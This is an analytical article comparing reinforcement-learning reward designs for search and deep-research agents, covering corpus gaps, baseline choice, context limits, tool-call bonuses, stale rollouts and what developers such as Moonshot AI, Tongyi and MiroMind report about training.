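The outcome-reward agent answered 1,697 of these 3,321 questions correctly at least once, and 831 of them correctly in all eight rollouts. That left 866 mixed groups, nearly 10% of the training set, with both correct and incorrect rollouts. In these groups, GRPO rewarded searches even though the correct answers probably came from memory or guesswork, whereas a question that every rollout fails only wastes computing time. The other three methods had between 698 and 890 mixed groups.

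Some of these answers may have had evidence, since another page can state the same fact as the missing one. Liu and colleagues checked more directly by looking for the answer in the text the agent retrieved. During their training runs, correct answers without such evidence made up only 2–3% of all rollouts. They used different models and questions, so the two figures don't contradict each other, but the 866 groups are best read as an upper estimate of the problem.

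Zhao and colleagues added the missing documents and retrained all four methods with Qwen3-8B. Here are the scores when every agent was tested on the repaired copy:

| Method | Trained on the 2018 copy | Trained on the repaired copy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 43.69 | 49.49 | 5.80 |
| GiGPO | 44.11 | 47.23 | 3.12 |
| IGPO | 43.70 | 49.12 | 5.42 |
| Tree-GRPO | 42.57 | 44.63 | 2.06 |

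Their conclusion that the corpus matters more than the training algorithm is a little too strong. The best and worst methods are 4.9 points apart on the repaired copy, which is more than GiGPO or Tree-GRPO gained from the repair. It is safer to say that the two effects are about the same size, which is still remarkable because many papers study the algorithms and few study the index.

The 2018 copy also made the differences between methods hard to see. When Zhao and colleagues trained and tested on it, all four methods scored between 35.8 and 36.9, and the outcome reward dropped from first place to third.

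In a further test, they removed the 3,321 unanswerable questions and trained on the remaining 5,679. Every method then scored 1.4 to 4.2 points higher than it had after training on all 9,000 with the 2018 copy. With those questions gone, the choice of training copy changed scores by only 0.2 to 1.0 points. Scores rose even though the agents trained on over a third less data, which is good evidence that the unanswerable questions had harmed training.

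### How each method changed the searches

To test whether training produced better queries, which final scores don't show, Zhao and colleagues ran the four Qwen3-8B agents on 2,000 unused questions with known supporting documents. Before each search, they gave the untrained model the same history and asked it for the next query. They compared the two queries' results on recall, the share of supporting documents found, and repeat rate, the share of retrieved documents the agent had already seen.

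| Method | Exact match | Searches | Recall, trained (untrained) | Repeat rate, trained (untrained) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 63.98 | 2.00 | 37.2 (41.7) | 4.2 (7.9) |
| GiGPO | 63.50 | 1.67 | 49.6 (40.0) | 10.5 (7.6) |
| IGPO | 66.08 | 3.00 | 43.1 (43.6) | 40.2 (36.0) |
| Tree-GRPO | 59.50 | 2.05 | 39.8 (42.6) | 26.5 (8.7) |

Only GiGPO improved the recall of the model's queries over the untrained model. Training with the outcome reward lowered recall by 4.5 points but made the agent less likely to retrieve the same documents again. The agent trained with IGPO searched the most, and two-fifths of what it retrieved was repeated.

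Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that step-level credit can overcorrect, improving one aspect of searching while worsening another. They attribute GiGPO's short rollouts to its discounting, which gives a search more credit when fewer steps separate it from a correct answer. IGPO rewards every informative search, and when the answer is wrong, those rewards dominate the update.

The explanation for GiGPO is well supported, because GiGPO averaged about 1.6 searches in all five combinations of model and format. IGPO was much less consistent, with averages from 1.0 to 3.0 searches across those combinations. With Qwen3-8B, its average fell from 3.0 to 1.5 when the batch size doubled. A single run with three searches per question is weak evidence that IGPO causes over-searching. The repetition added a search per question but did not obviously hurt accuracy, since IGPO had the highest exact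 match on these 2,000 questions.

### Longer searches, stale rollouts and more data

The comparison so far allowed only four turns. When Zhao and colleagues raised the limit, in both training and testing, the outcome reward lost its lead:

| Maximum turns | Outcome reward | GiGPO | IGPO | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 49.49 | 47.23 | 49.12 | 44.63 |
| 8 | 44.29 | 43.39 | 45.18 | 44.74 |
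| 16 | 37.87 | 44.96 | 42.21 | 42.69 |
| 32 | 43.25 | 42.29 | 44.89 | 44.29 |

A step-level method scored highest at 8, 16 and 32 turns, and at 16 turns the outcome reward came last by more than four points. These are again single runs, so the outcome reward's low score at 16 turns may be partly bad luck. But the ranking fits the theory that a single final reward becomes noisier as more searches share it. The ranking is also a reason not to assume that the headline result holds for longer tasks.

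The longer turn limits did not improve any agent and made some worse. With a 32-turn limit, the outcome-reward agent averaged 5.4 searches and the others between 1.4 and 2.5, according to the detailed results (the main text gives higher figures). Zhao and colleagues point out that eight searches are nearly always enough for these datasets, so the extra turns were of little use.

Allowing agents more turns at test time than in training raised scores by at most half a point, but allowing fewer could lower them sharply. An outcome-reward agent trained with eight turns averaged four searches, and its score fell from 44.3 to 21.0 when it was limited to four turns at test time. GiGPO's agent averaged only 1.4 searches and scored 43.4 with or without the four-turn limit.

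Batch size affected how outdated the rollouts were. Each update used 16 questions, so a batch of 32 gave two updates and a batch of 512 gave 32 updates, most of them on rollouts from an outdated policy. With Qwen3-8B, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 lowered the score by 6.4 points with the outcome reward, 8.5 with GiGPO, 9.4 with IGPO and 1.9 with Tree-GRPO. Qwen2.5-7B Instruct showed no clear trend, so tolerance for outdated rollouts seems to depend on the model.

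More varied training data made training steadier but didn't consistently make the agents better. Zhao and colleagues compared runs of about 700 steps that made five passes through 9,000 questions, three through 15,000 or one through 45,000. At least one method collapsed with each of the two smaller sets. The best checkpoint trained with the outcome reward scored 46.3 with 9,000 questions and 43.3 with 45,000. Performance usually peaked in the first half of training, so picking the right checkpoint mattered more than having new questions.

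All of these tests used a local index. Zhao and colleagues ran about 100 experiments and say they could not repeat them online because of web-search fees. They also excluded every method that uses labelled evidence.

### A 14-point gap that was mostly something else

A study of customer service agents shows how easily a test meant to compare rewards can end up comparing settings instead. Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, trained agents on an airline benchmark called Tau-Bench. The agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up reservations and changes them. It succeeds if the database ends up in the correct state.

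They first trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters on this final result alone, and it passed 68% of the tests. Then they added a reward for each turn. An exactly correct tool call earned 1.0, a partly correct one at least 0.5, a lookup 0.3 and any other change to the database 0.1, with small penalties for errors and duplicates. With these rewards, the agent passed only 54% of the tests, fewer than the 58% it passed before any reinforcement learning.

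Modecrua and colleagues attribute 70% of this 14-point gap, or about 10 points, to the learning rate, which was 3 × 10⁻⁶ with the final reward alone and 1 × 10⁻⁶ with the turn rewards. They attribute another 25% to updates on turns that didn't affect the outcome, and the last 5% to turns where the combined advantage had the wrong sign. For example, a lookup's own reward gave it an average advantage of +0.05, but adding the outcome term lowered the advantage to −0.65.

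Even this breakdown is only an estimate, because Modecrua and colleagues report no run that changes only the learning rate. The agents also trained for different lengths of time, 60 steps for the 68% agent and 187 for the 54% agent. That difference may matter a lot, because a smaller model trained on final rewards got much worse after step 70. An earlier version of the 30-billion-parameter agent, which used ordinary GRPO and no turn rewards, also scored 54% after 480 steps.

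Iterative Reward Calibration is a method for choosing better turn rewards. After rollouts are collected, it measures how strongly each kind of turn correlates with success. Kinds of turn with almost no correlation get no reward, and the others get a reward proportional to their correlation. The method then checks that the resulting advantages have the intended sign, and repeats the process if they don't.

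Lookups were almost equally common in successful and failed rollouts, so their reward went from 0.3 to 0. Database changes that weren't part of the correct solution were slightly more common in failures, and their reward went from 0.1 to −0.1. But a useful step can fail this test. If every agent looks up the reservation first, lookups won't correlate with success, even though no agent could succeed without one.

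With calibrated rewards and a weaker outcome term, the large agent passed 69.5% of its attempts. The test had 50 tasks with four attempts at each, so its lead over the agent trained on the final reward alone was three attempts out of 200. Even if all 200 were independent, each score would have a standard error of about three points. Calibration clearly repaired the harm done by badly chosen turn rewards, but the results don't show that calibrated turn rewards are better than no turn rewards.

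### Which positive results survive?

Two earlier results are better supported than most. In one, Huang and colleagues rewarded queries for retrieving annotated facts, and most of the resulting gain disappeared when they shuffled the credit.

The other is Grounded Credit Assignment, which makes small adjustments to the outcome credit. Liu and colleagues retrained Search-R1 in the same setting for the comparison, and three runs of their own method with a 3B model had a standard deviation of only 0.56. The gain is 5.7 points, and still 4.8 when Bamboogle is excluded.

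The same paper shows how much Bamboogle's 125 questions can distort an average. It lists averages of 42.1 for GiGPO, which uses step-level credit, and 37.4 for Search-R1. GiGPO's lead comes entirely from Bamboogle, where it scores 64.1 against 28.0 for Search-R1. Over the other six datasets, GiGPO averages 38.4 and Search-R1 38.9, which agrees with the near tie that Zhao and colleagues found. Their own averages count every question equally, so Bamboogle makes up only 3% of the total.

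The two stronger results both come from methods that check whether a search retrieved the evidence, using the reference answer or annotated facts, and this may explain the disagreement. GiGPO and Tree-GRPO compare only outcomes, and IGPO relies on the model's own probabilities. Perhaps step-level credit helps when it adds reliable new information and otherwise adds mostly noise. This is a guess, because nobody has run the evidence-based methods in Zhao and colleagues' set-up. Grounded Credit Assignment also trained on the 2018 Wikipedia copy, so its gain might shrink or grow on a repaired one.

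### Which Search-R1?

A method's reported gain depends as much on the baseline as on the method, and the scores reported for "Search-R1 with a 3B model" can differ widely. All figures below are average exact match on the same seven datasets, for versions of Qwen2.5-3B.

| Source | Model variant | Algorithm | Reward | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* | Not stated, apparently Base | PPO | Exact match | 28.9 |
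| Jin and colleagues | Base | PPO | Exact match | 30.3 |
| Jin and colleagues | Base | GRPO | Exact match | 31.2 |
| Jin and colleagues | Instruct | PPO | Exact match | 32.5 |
| Jin and colleagues | Instruct | GRPO | Exact match | 33.6 |
| Liu and colleagues | Instruct | GRPO | Exact match and format | 37.4 |
| Li and colleagues | Instruct | GRPO | Token F1 | 38.8 |

Readers are most likely to see three figures, 28.9, 33.6 and 37.4, which span 8.5 points. If the 28.9 comes from the base model, its closest published counterpart is 30.3, so 1.4 points reflect a failure to reproduce the original result. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* acknowledges this failure and cites another team that had the same problem. Switching from the base model with PPO to the instruction-tuned model with GRPO accounts for another 3.3 points. The remaining 3.8 points are the difference between two groups'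 results with the same model variant and algorithm. Liu and colleagues used JSON tool calls and a limit of five turns, either of which might explain part of that difference.

The choice of baseline can therefore affect a paper's reported gain more than the method does. Grounded Credit Assignment scores 43.1, which is 5.7 points above its own baseline, 9.5 above the published baseline of 33.6 and 14.2 above another baseline of 28.9. SAPO's reported gain of 10.6 points shrank to 4.1 against a retrained baseline. The best 3B agent in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* scored 33.1, which was 4.2 points above that paper's baseline but below the instruction-tuned Search-R1 that Jin and colleagues had published a year earlier.

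The smaller gains may still be real, but a score copied from another paper can't serve as the control, because these baselines differ by more than the gains reported for most methods.

### A fairer test

A convincing comparison would start every method from the same checkpoint, with the same prompt, tool format, turn limit and answer grading. It would also need the following:

- **An index that contains the evidence.** Otherwise some of the reward goes to memory, and the methods may look more alike than they are.
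- **Equal tuning.** Using one learning rate for every method can be unfair to some of them, but so can choosing rates informally. Each method should get the same number of trial runs, and the paper should report them all.
- **Equal computing and search costs.** If a step-level method needs a judge or extra branches, the outcome reward should get the same budget to spend on more rollouts. Zhao and colleagues used groups of eight, and Pu and colleagues' CANOPY results suggest that an outcome reward may need larger ones.
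- **A shuffled control,** to separate the benefit of crediting the right search from the benefit of having any extra signal.
- **Separate questions for choosing checkpoints,** because agents often peak early and then get worse.

It would also need repeated training runs. If scores vary between runs with standard deviation s, and each method has n runs, the standard error of the difference between two methods is s · √(2/n). For a gap of d points to be twice that error, each method needs

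n = 8s² / d²

Three runs per method are enough to detect a one-point gap if the standard deviation is 0.56, the figure Liu and colleagues report. Detecting a two-point gap would take eight runs per method if the standard deviation were 2 points, which is plausible given how much Zhao and colleagues' scores varied with batch size.

Running each method three times in all five of Zhao and colleagues' combinations would take a lot of computing, but it is feasible. It would require 60 runs, fewer than the roughly 100 they did in total. Each of their runs took between 3 and 50 hours on eight graphics processors, with eight more serving the search index.

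## What changes when an episode runs to dozens of live web searches?

Most of the comparisons so far allowed only a few searches of a fixed index, but commercial agents search for much longer. The agent described in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) takes an average of 23 steps per task and looks through more than 200 URLs. A rollout of that length can run out of context window before the agent answers, or fill it with old results that distract the agent. The search engine may return different pages for the same query, tools may fail, and training may change the policy before the rollout finishes.

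### Running out of room

A model can only read a limited amount of text at once. *LEXIHORIZON* (Nong, Wen and Liu, 2026) tested how this limit affects training on live searches. They trained Qwen3.5-9B with GSPO, using 16 rollouts per question. Their agent, LexiHorizon, had a context limit of roughly 128,000 tokens. The software kept only the five latest tool results in full and replaced older ones with a short marker, but it left the agent's own reasoning and queries in place. If the agent had written that the singer was Britney Spears, that note would remain after the text of the page was removed.

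They then retrained the agent twice, once with a limit of 64K tokens and once with a limit of 128K but with all the old results kept. The table gives average accuracy over eight attempts per question and the share of attempts that produced a valid answer. The benchmarks are xbench-DeepSearch, WebWalkerQA (which tests moving around websites) and BrowseComp-ZH.

| Version | xbench | WebWalkerQA | BrowseComp-ZH | Valid answers |
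|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51.1% | 32.0% | 36.4% | 87.60% |
| LexiHorizon | 59.8% | 35.9% | 38.5% | 99.88% |
| 64K limit | 22.8% | 15.6% | 12.8% | 66.97% |
| All tool results kept | 49.6% | 30.0% | 31.6% | 96.00% |

Both altered versions scored below the untrained model on all three benchmarks. With the 64K limit, rollouts kept hitting the limit during training. The agent then began to write and search less, and its reward and entropy fell to near zero. The 66.97% may therefore reflect a collapsed policy as much as a lack of space. At test time, 95% of the fully trained agent's final contexts were under about 28,300 tokens. It isn't obvious why rollouts with the same five-result window would exceed 64K, unless the limit also counts text that the window has removed.

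When the agent kept every old result, reward stayed flat throughout training, whereas it rose steadily with the window. The agent trained with the window also made more tool calls at test time (an average of 54.9, against 29.5), but its final context was less than half as long.

The window loses some evidence. Nong and colleagues found 55 rollouts in which the software removed a result containing valid evidence for the answer. In 44 of them, the agent had already recorded the evidence in its reasoning. The other 11, in which the evidence was lost, all had more than 40 tool calls, so the method is least reliable in the longest searches.

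The gains over the untrained model were 8.7, 3.9 and 2.1 points. Nong and colleagues also report a lead of up to 23.8 points over MiroThinker-1.7-mini, another open search agent, but this comparison is hard to trust. They measured that agent at 32.0% on BrowseComp-ZH, while its developer, MiroMind, reports 72.3% in *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026). MiroMind used its own tools, a 256K context and up to five restarts. In the LexiHorizon test, almost 17% of the agent's tool calls failed, and it gave a valid answer only 60% of the time.

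### Paying the agent to keep searching

LexiHorizon's reward includes a bonus for tool calls. A judge model grades each answer y as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and the main reward is 0.9y. An agent that made N tool calls also receives

bonus = 0.9y · min(0.005N, 0.15)

The bonus stops growing at 30 calls, and a wrong answer earns none. A fully correct answer earns 0.945 after 10 calls and 1.035 after 30, before penalties and a final cap on the total. The bonus can't make up for a worse answer, because a grade of 0.75 with the full bonus earns 0.776, less than the 0.9 for a fully correct answer with no calls. *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (2026) uses a less careful version for a research agent, adding credit for up to three tool calls regardless of answer quality.

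The bonus can still distort training on questions the agent has mastered. Suppose all 16 rollouts are fully correct, but half made 10 calls and half made 30. Without the bonus, their rewards would be identical and the group would have no effect on training. With it, dividing by the standard deviation gives the longer rollouts an advantage of +1 and the shorter ones −1, as if the shorter ones had answered incorrectly. Training then pushes the agent to search more on these questions, even though 10 calls were enough.

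*Long-MDR* (2026), a report on agents that research questions involving images, avoids this magnification by subtracting the group's mean but not dividing by the standard deviation. The two advantages in the example would then be only ±0.045. The reward in *Long-MDR* is a judge's score for the answer, with penalties for repeating searches and for giving up after very few tool calls.

Nobody has tested how much the bonus contributes to LexiHorizon's results, because every version in the table above includes it. The ablations isolate the context limit and the window. The bonus can't directly explain why the full agent averages 55 calls, since the last 25 don't increase it.

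Nong and colleagues separately tested a reset. Once the agent has written 32,768 tokens, the reset discards the rollout's history and restarts the agent from the question. Training with resets raised the score on BrowseComp-ZH by 1.9 points, lowered it on xbench by 2.3 and left it unchanged on WebWalkerQA.

Moonshot AI went in the opposite direction and rewarded shorter searches. If a correct rollout has T steps, step i receives

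r · γ^(T − i)

where r is the outcome reward and γ is between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.95, for example, the first step earns 0.38 in a 20-step rollout and 0.14 in a 40-step one. The two companies' agents may have had different faults to correct, so these choices don't necessarily conflict.

### When one rollout becomes several

Other agents compress their history. Moonshot AI found that an agent with no memory management could overflow its context within 10 steps. A context manager that kept important information and dropped unneeded documents extended rollouts to more than 50 steps. In an early test, an agent trained with the context manager took 30% more steps and performed better than one trained without it.

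Compression complicates the update because training has to calculate each token's probability from the context the model actually saw. A rollout whose history changes may therefore become several training sequences, or segments. *Traverse* (2026) points out that this changes how much each rollout counts. Suppose one of five rollouts splits into four segments and the others stay whole. If the software averages over segments, the split rollout supplies four of the eight segments and makes up 50% of the update instead of 20%.

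*Traverse* takes its learning signal from the final segment because that segment is closest to the outcome. The agent still has a reason to save its notes in time, because if it neither saves them nor answers before the context overflows, the current segment becomes the last one and receives a penalty.

### FALCA: a second agent that looks for contradictions

A long search also gives an agent more time to become fixed on a wrong answer. In FALCA, a system by Dou and colleagues, a Searcher periodically compresses its history and lists its candidate answers. A separate Falsifier then searches for evidence against each candidate. The Falsifier's report marks the candidate as rejected, surviving or uncertain, and goes into the Searcher's new context. In one example, the Searcher had settled on Alibaba as the company a question described. The Falsifier found that Alibaba's listing year, its finance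 chief's background and the appointment date didn't match the question, and the Searcher moved on to the correct company, VNET.

FALCA rewards the Searcher at three levels:

A = λ₁ · R(rollout)/√K + λ₂ · R(segment) + λ₃ · R(turn)

The weights λ add up to 1, and K is the number of segments.

- **Rollout:** 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Dividing by √K limits the extra weight of long rollouts. With four segments, the total outcome credit is twice that of an unsplit rollout, instead of four times.
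- **Segment:** credit for reaching an intermediate fact, shared among the segments since the previous one. If the agent identifies Spears in its second segment and her birthplace in its third, and each fact is worth 0.5, the three segments earn 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5.
- **Turn:** a judge's rating of harmful, neutral, useful or critical, worth 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

None of these terms can be negative, so FALCA never directly penalises a good early search for a later mistake. But a neutral search gets 1/3 even when the rollout fails, so training makes the agent slightly more likely to search that way again. That may be one reason the agent averaged 63.6 searches, compared with 47.7 under GRPO-style training. Dou and colleagues interpret the increase as more persistent exploration.

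They trained a 4B model and report averages over five benchmarks:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full FALCA | 64.7 |
| GRPO-style advantages | 61.2 |
| Imitation only, no reinforcement learning | 60.5 |
| Reinforcement learning with the outcome reward only | 60.1 |
| No Falsifier | 52.8 |

In this set-up, reinforcement learning with only the outcome reward did no better than stopping after imitation. Most of the short-search experiments got better results from a single final reward. The Falsifier mattered more than any choice of reward, although it also adds searches. Before any of this training, adding it raised the same model's average from 51.8 to 55.5, and more than half of that gain came from one benchmark, WideSearch.

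Two of the five benchmarks have only 100 questions each, so the 3.5-point gain over GRPO-style training needs to be replicated. FALCA's search tool used a local index, so the experiment tests long episodes but not the unreliability of a live search engine.

### Failures that aren't the agent's fault

A long rollout is likely to include at least one failed tool call. If 2% of calls fail independently, a rollout with 55 calls has a 67% chance of at least one failure. LexiHorizon's failure rate was 12.8% before training and 2.0% after, compared with 4.0% for an untrained 27B model. All three used the same tools, so many of the failures probably came from how the models called them.

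Failures on the web's side are harder to handle because training can penalize the agent for them, as with the server crashes in the CANOPY runs. Alibaba's *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a layer of software between the agent and the web that stores results, retries failed calls and switches to a backup search service. The team also built an offline copy of Wikipedia for quick experiments, and reward rose there much as it did on the live web.

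The Tongyi team concludes that good data and a stable environment matter more than the choice of algorithm. Zhao and colleagues' test with the repaired Wikipedia index is consistent with this, but the Tongyi report includes no experiment that directly compares the effects of data and environment with the effect of the algorithm.

MiroMind removes some affected rollouts altogether. *MiroThinker* (2025) drops correct rollouts with problems such as more than five network errors in a row, since they don't show a sensible way to solve the problem. It also drops wrong ones that repeat the same action, stop too early or lack a properly formatted answer. Like SimpleTIR's filter, this keeps nonsense out of the update, but the agent learns nothing from those failures. *OneSearch-VL* (2026), which covers agents that research images and videos, keeps more of the data by training on the valid part of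 a rollout before a tool failure ends it.

The Tongyi team similarly leaves some failed rollouts out of the loss, including those that hit the length limit without answering, because in early experiments training on every failed rollout made the policy unstable and sometimes led to collapse. Suppose one of five rollouts is correct, two are wrong and two hit the length limit. Tongyi's version of GRPO subtracts the mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation, so the correct rollout gets an advantage of +0.8 and the others get −0.2 each. If the two rollouts that hit the limit still count toward the mean, leaving them out of the loss halves the total negative advantage, from −0.8 to −0.4.

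This may help explain why a tight limit was less harmful for Tongyi than for LexiHorizon, where a cut-off rollout gets no credit and a penalty for the missing answer. Tongyi's reward rose steadily in training runs with limits of 32K, 48K and 64K tokens. The 64K agent reached the highest reward, while the 32K agent learned to write shorter responses. However, the Tongyi model had much more preparation before reinforcement learning, so the treatment of cut-off rollouts is only one possible explanation.

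### Slow rollouts and a moving policy

Some rollouts take far longer than others, and a training program that waits for all of them leaves expensive hardware idle. If 5% of rollouts are very slow, about 56% of groups of 16 will contain at least one slow rollout.

*MiroThinker* describes a simple solution, which is to start the update once enough rollouts have finished and put the unfinished tasks back in the queue. But hard questions tend to need long rollouts, so this can fill the training data with easy questions. MiroMind's later agent, MiroThinker-1.7, therefore gives priority to slow rollouts.

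Asynchronous training lets rollouts continue while the policy changes, so they can become stale. *BRACE* (2026) defines staleness as the number of policy versions between the one that generated a rollout and the one trained on it. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the delay during generation from the delay afterwards. If a rollout starts under version 100, finishes under version 106 and enters an update at version 108, six steps of staleness come from generation and two from waiting. Discarding the stalest rollouts would again remove more of the hard questions.

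Clipping gives only partial protection. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Stale but Stable*, explain that it acts on the tokens the old policy wrote, so it doesn't limit how far the policy as a whole has moved. They adjust the clipping range to how stale the data is, and report that this stabilised asynchronous training of a 30B model. A critic can go stale too, because it learns to predict the success of the older policy. *BRACE* proposes a correction for this and tests it on the Search-R1 task. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* trains on single rollouts instead of groups, so it doesn't have to wait for the slowest rollout in a group.

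The Tongyi team and MiroMind are more cautious. Tongyi's rollouts run independently of one another, but every update uses data from the latest policy. MiroMind uses each batch for only one update.

### What the developers report

The table summarises the training of four agents, as their developers describe it. The BrowseComp scores are for a single agent, without the extra verification or parallel attempts described below.

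| Agent | Reward | Optimiser | Failed or cut-off rollouts | Length of search | BrowseComp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Researcher (June 2025) | Outcome, favouring short correct rollouts | Mainly REINFORCE | Context manager delays overflow | 23 steps on average | Not reported |
| Tongyi DeepResearch (October 2025) | 1 if correct, otherwise 0 | GRPO variant | Leaves some failures out of the loss | Up to 128 tool calls | 43.4% |
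| MiroThinker v1.0, 72B (November 2025) | Correctness minus a format penalty | GRPO variant | Filters faulty rollouts and requeues unfinished tasks | Up to 600 tool calls | 47.1% |
| MiroThinker-1.7 (March 2026) | Correctness minus a format penalty | GRPO variant | Gives slow rollouts priority | Up to 300 turns per attempt | 74.0% |

The scores are weak evidence of which reward is best, because the agents also differ in size, data and search budget. Extra work at test time can also change a score substantially. Running several Tongyi agents in parallel and combining their reports raised BrowseComp from 43.4% to 58.3%. MiroThinker-H1, which adds checks on individual steps and on the final chain of evidence, scored 88.2%, which is 14.2 points higher than MiroThinker-1.7. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports 69.0% for a general-purpose model that discards its old context when the context grows too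 long and can continue for up to 1,000 steps.

All four agents in the table relied on outcome rewards, with at most a format penalty or a discount for length. Reinforcement learning with these rewards still raised MiroThinker v1.0's scores by 8 to 10 points on average and made the agent search much longer, although MiroMind says some of the extra tool calls were redundant. Moonshot AI reports that Kimi-Researcher went from 8.6% to 26.9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, almost entirely through reinforcement learning.

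But both models also learned individual steps from sources other than the final reward. Before reinforcement learning, MiroMind took single turns from successful rollouts, rewrote them to improve the reasoning or summary, and trained MiroThinker-1.7 to imitate them. Tongyi's model also practised planning and decision-making on synthetic examples. This made learning from the outcome reward much easier than in Search-R1, which started without any demonstrations of searching.

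To prevent the kind of collapse seen in smaller agents, MiroThinker-1.7's training also applies a stronger KL penalty to unlikely tokens in failed rollouts, which is meant to keep their probability from falling further and further. MiroMind reports no comparison of training with and without this penalty.

Newer projects, most of them smaller, more often reward intermediate steps. FALCA and ABSeeker both do this, with ABSeeker scoring each turn against known clues. *OneSearch-VL* adds rewards for good queries and for evidence. It is too early to say whether the largest developers will do the same.

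Much of the information needed to compare these systems is missing. MiroMind doesn't give the weights of its correctness reward and format penalty, and the Tongyi team names only one kind of failure that it excludes from the loss. Nong and colleagues note that the training of commercial systems such as OpenAI's and Google's research agents remains largely inaccessible. Neither MiroMind nor the Tongyi team reports comparing a final reward alone with scores for individual searches on the same agent, so their choice of a final reward isn't evidence that scoring individual searches would have done worse.
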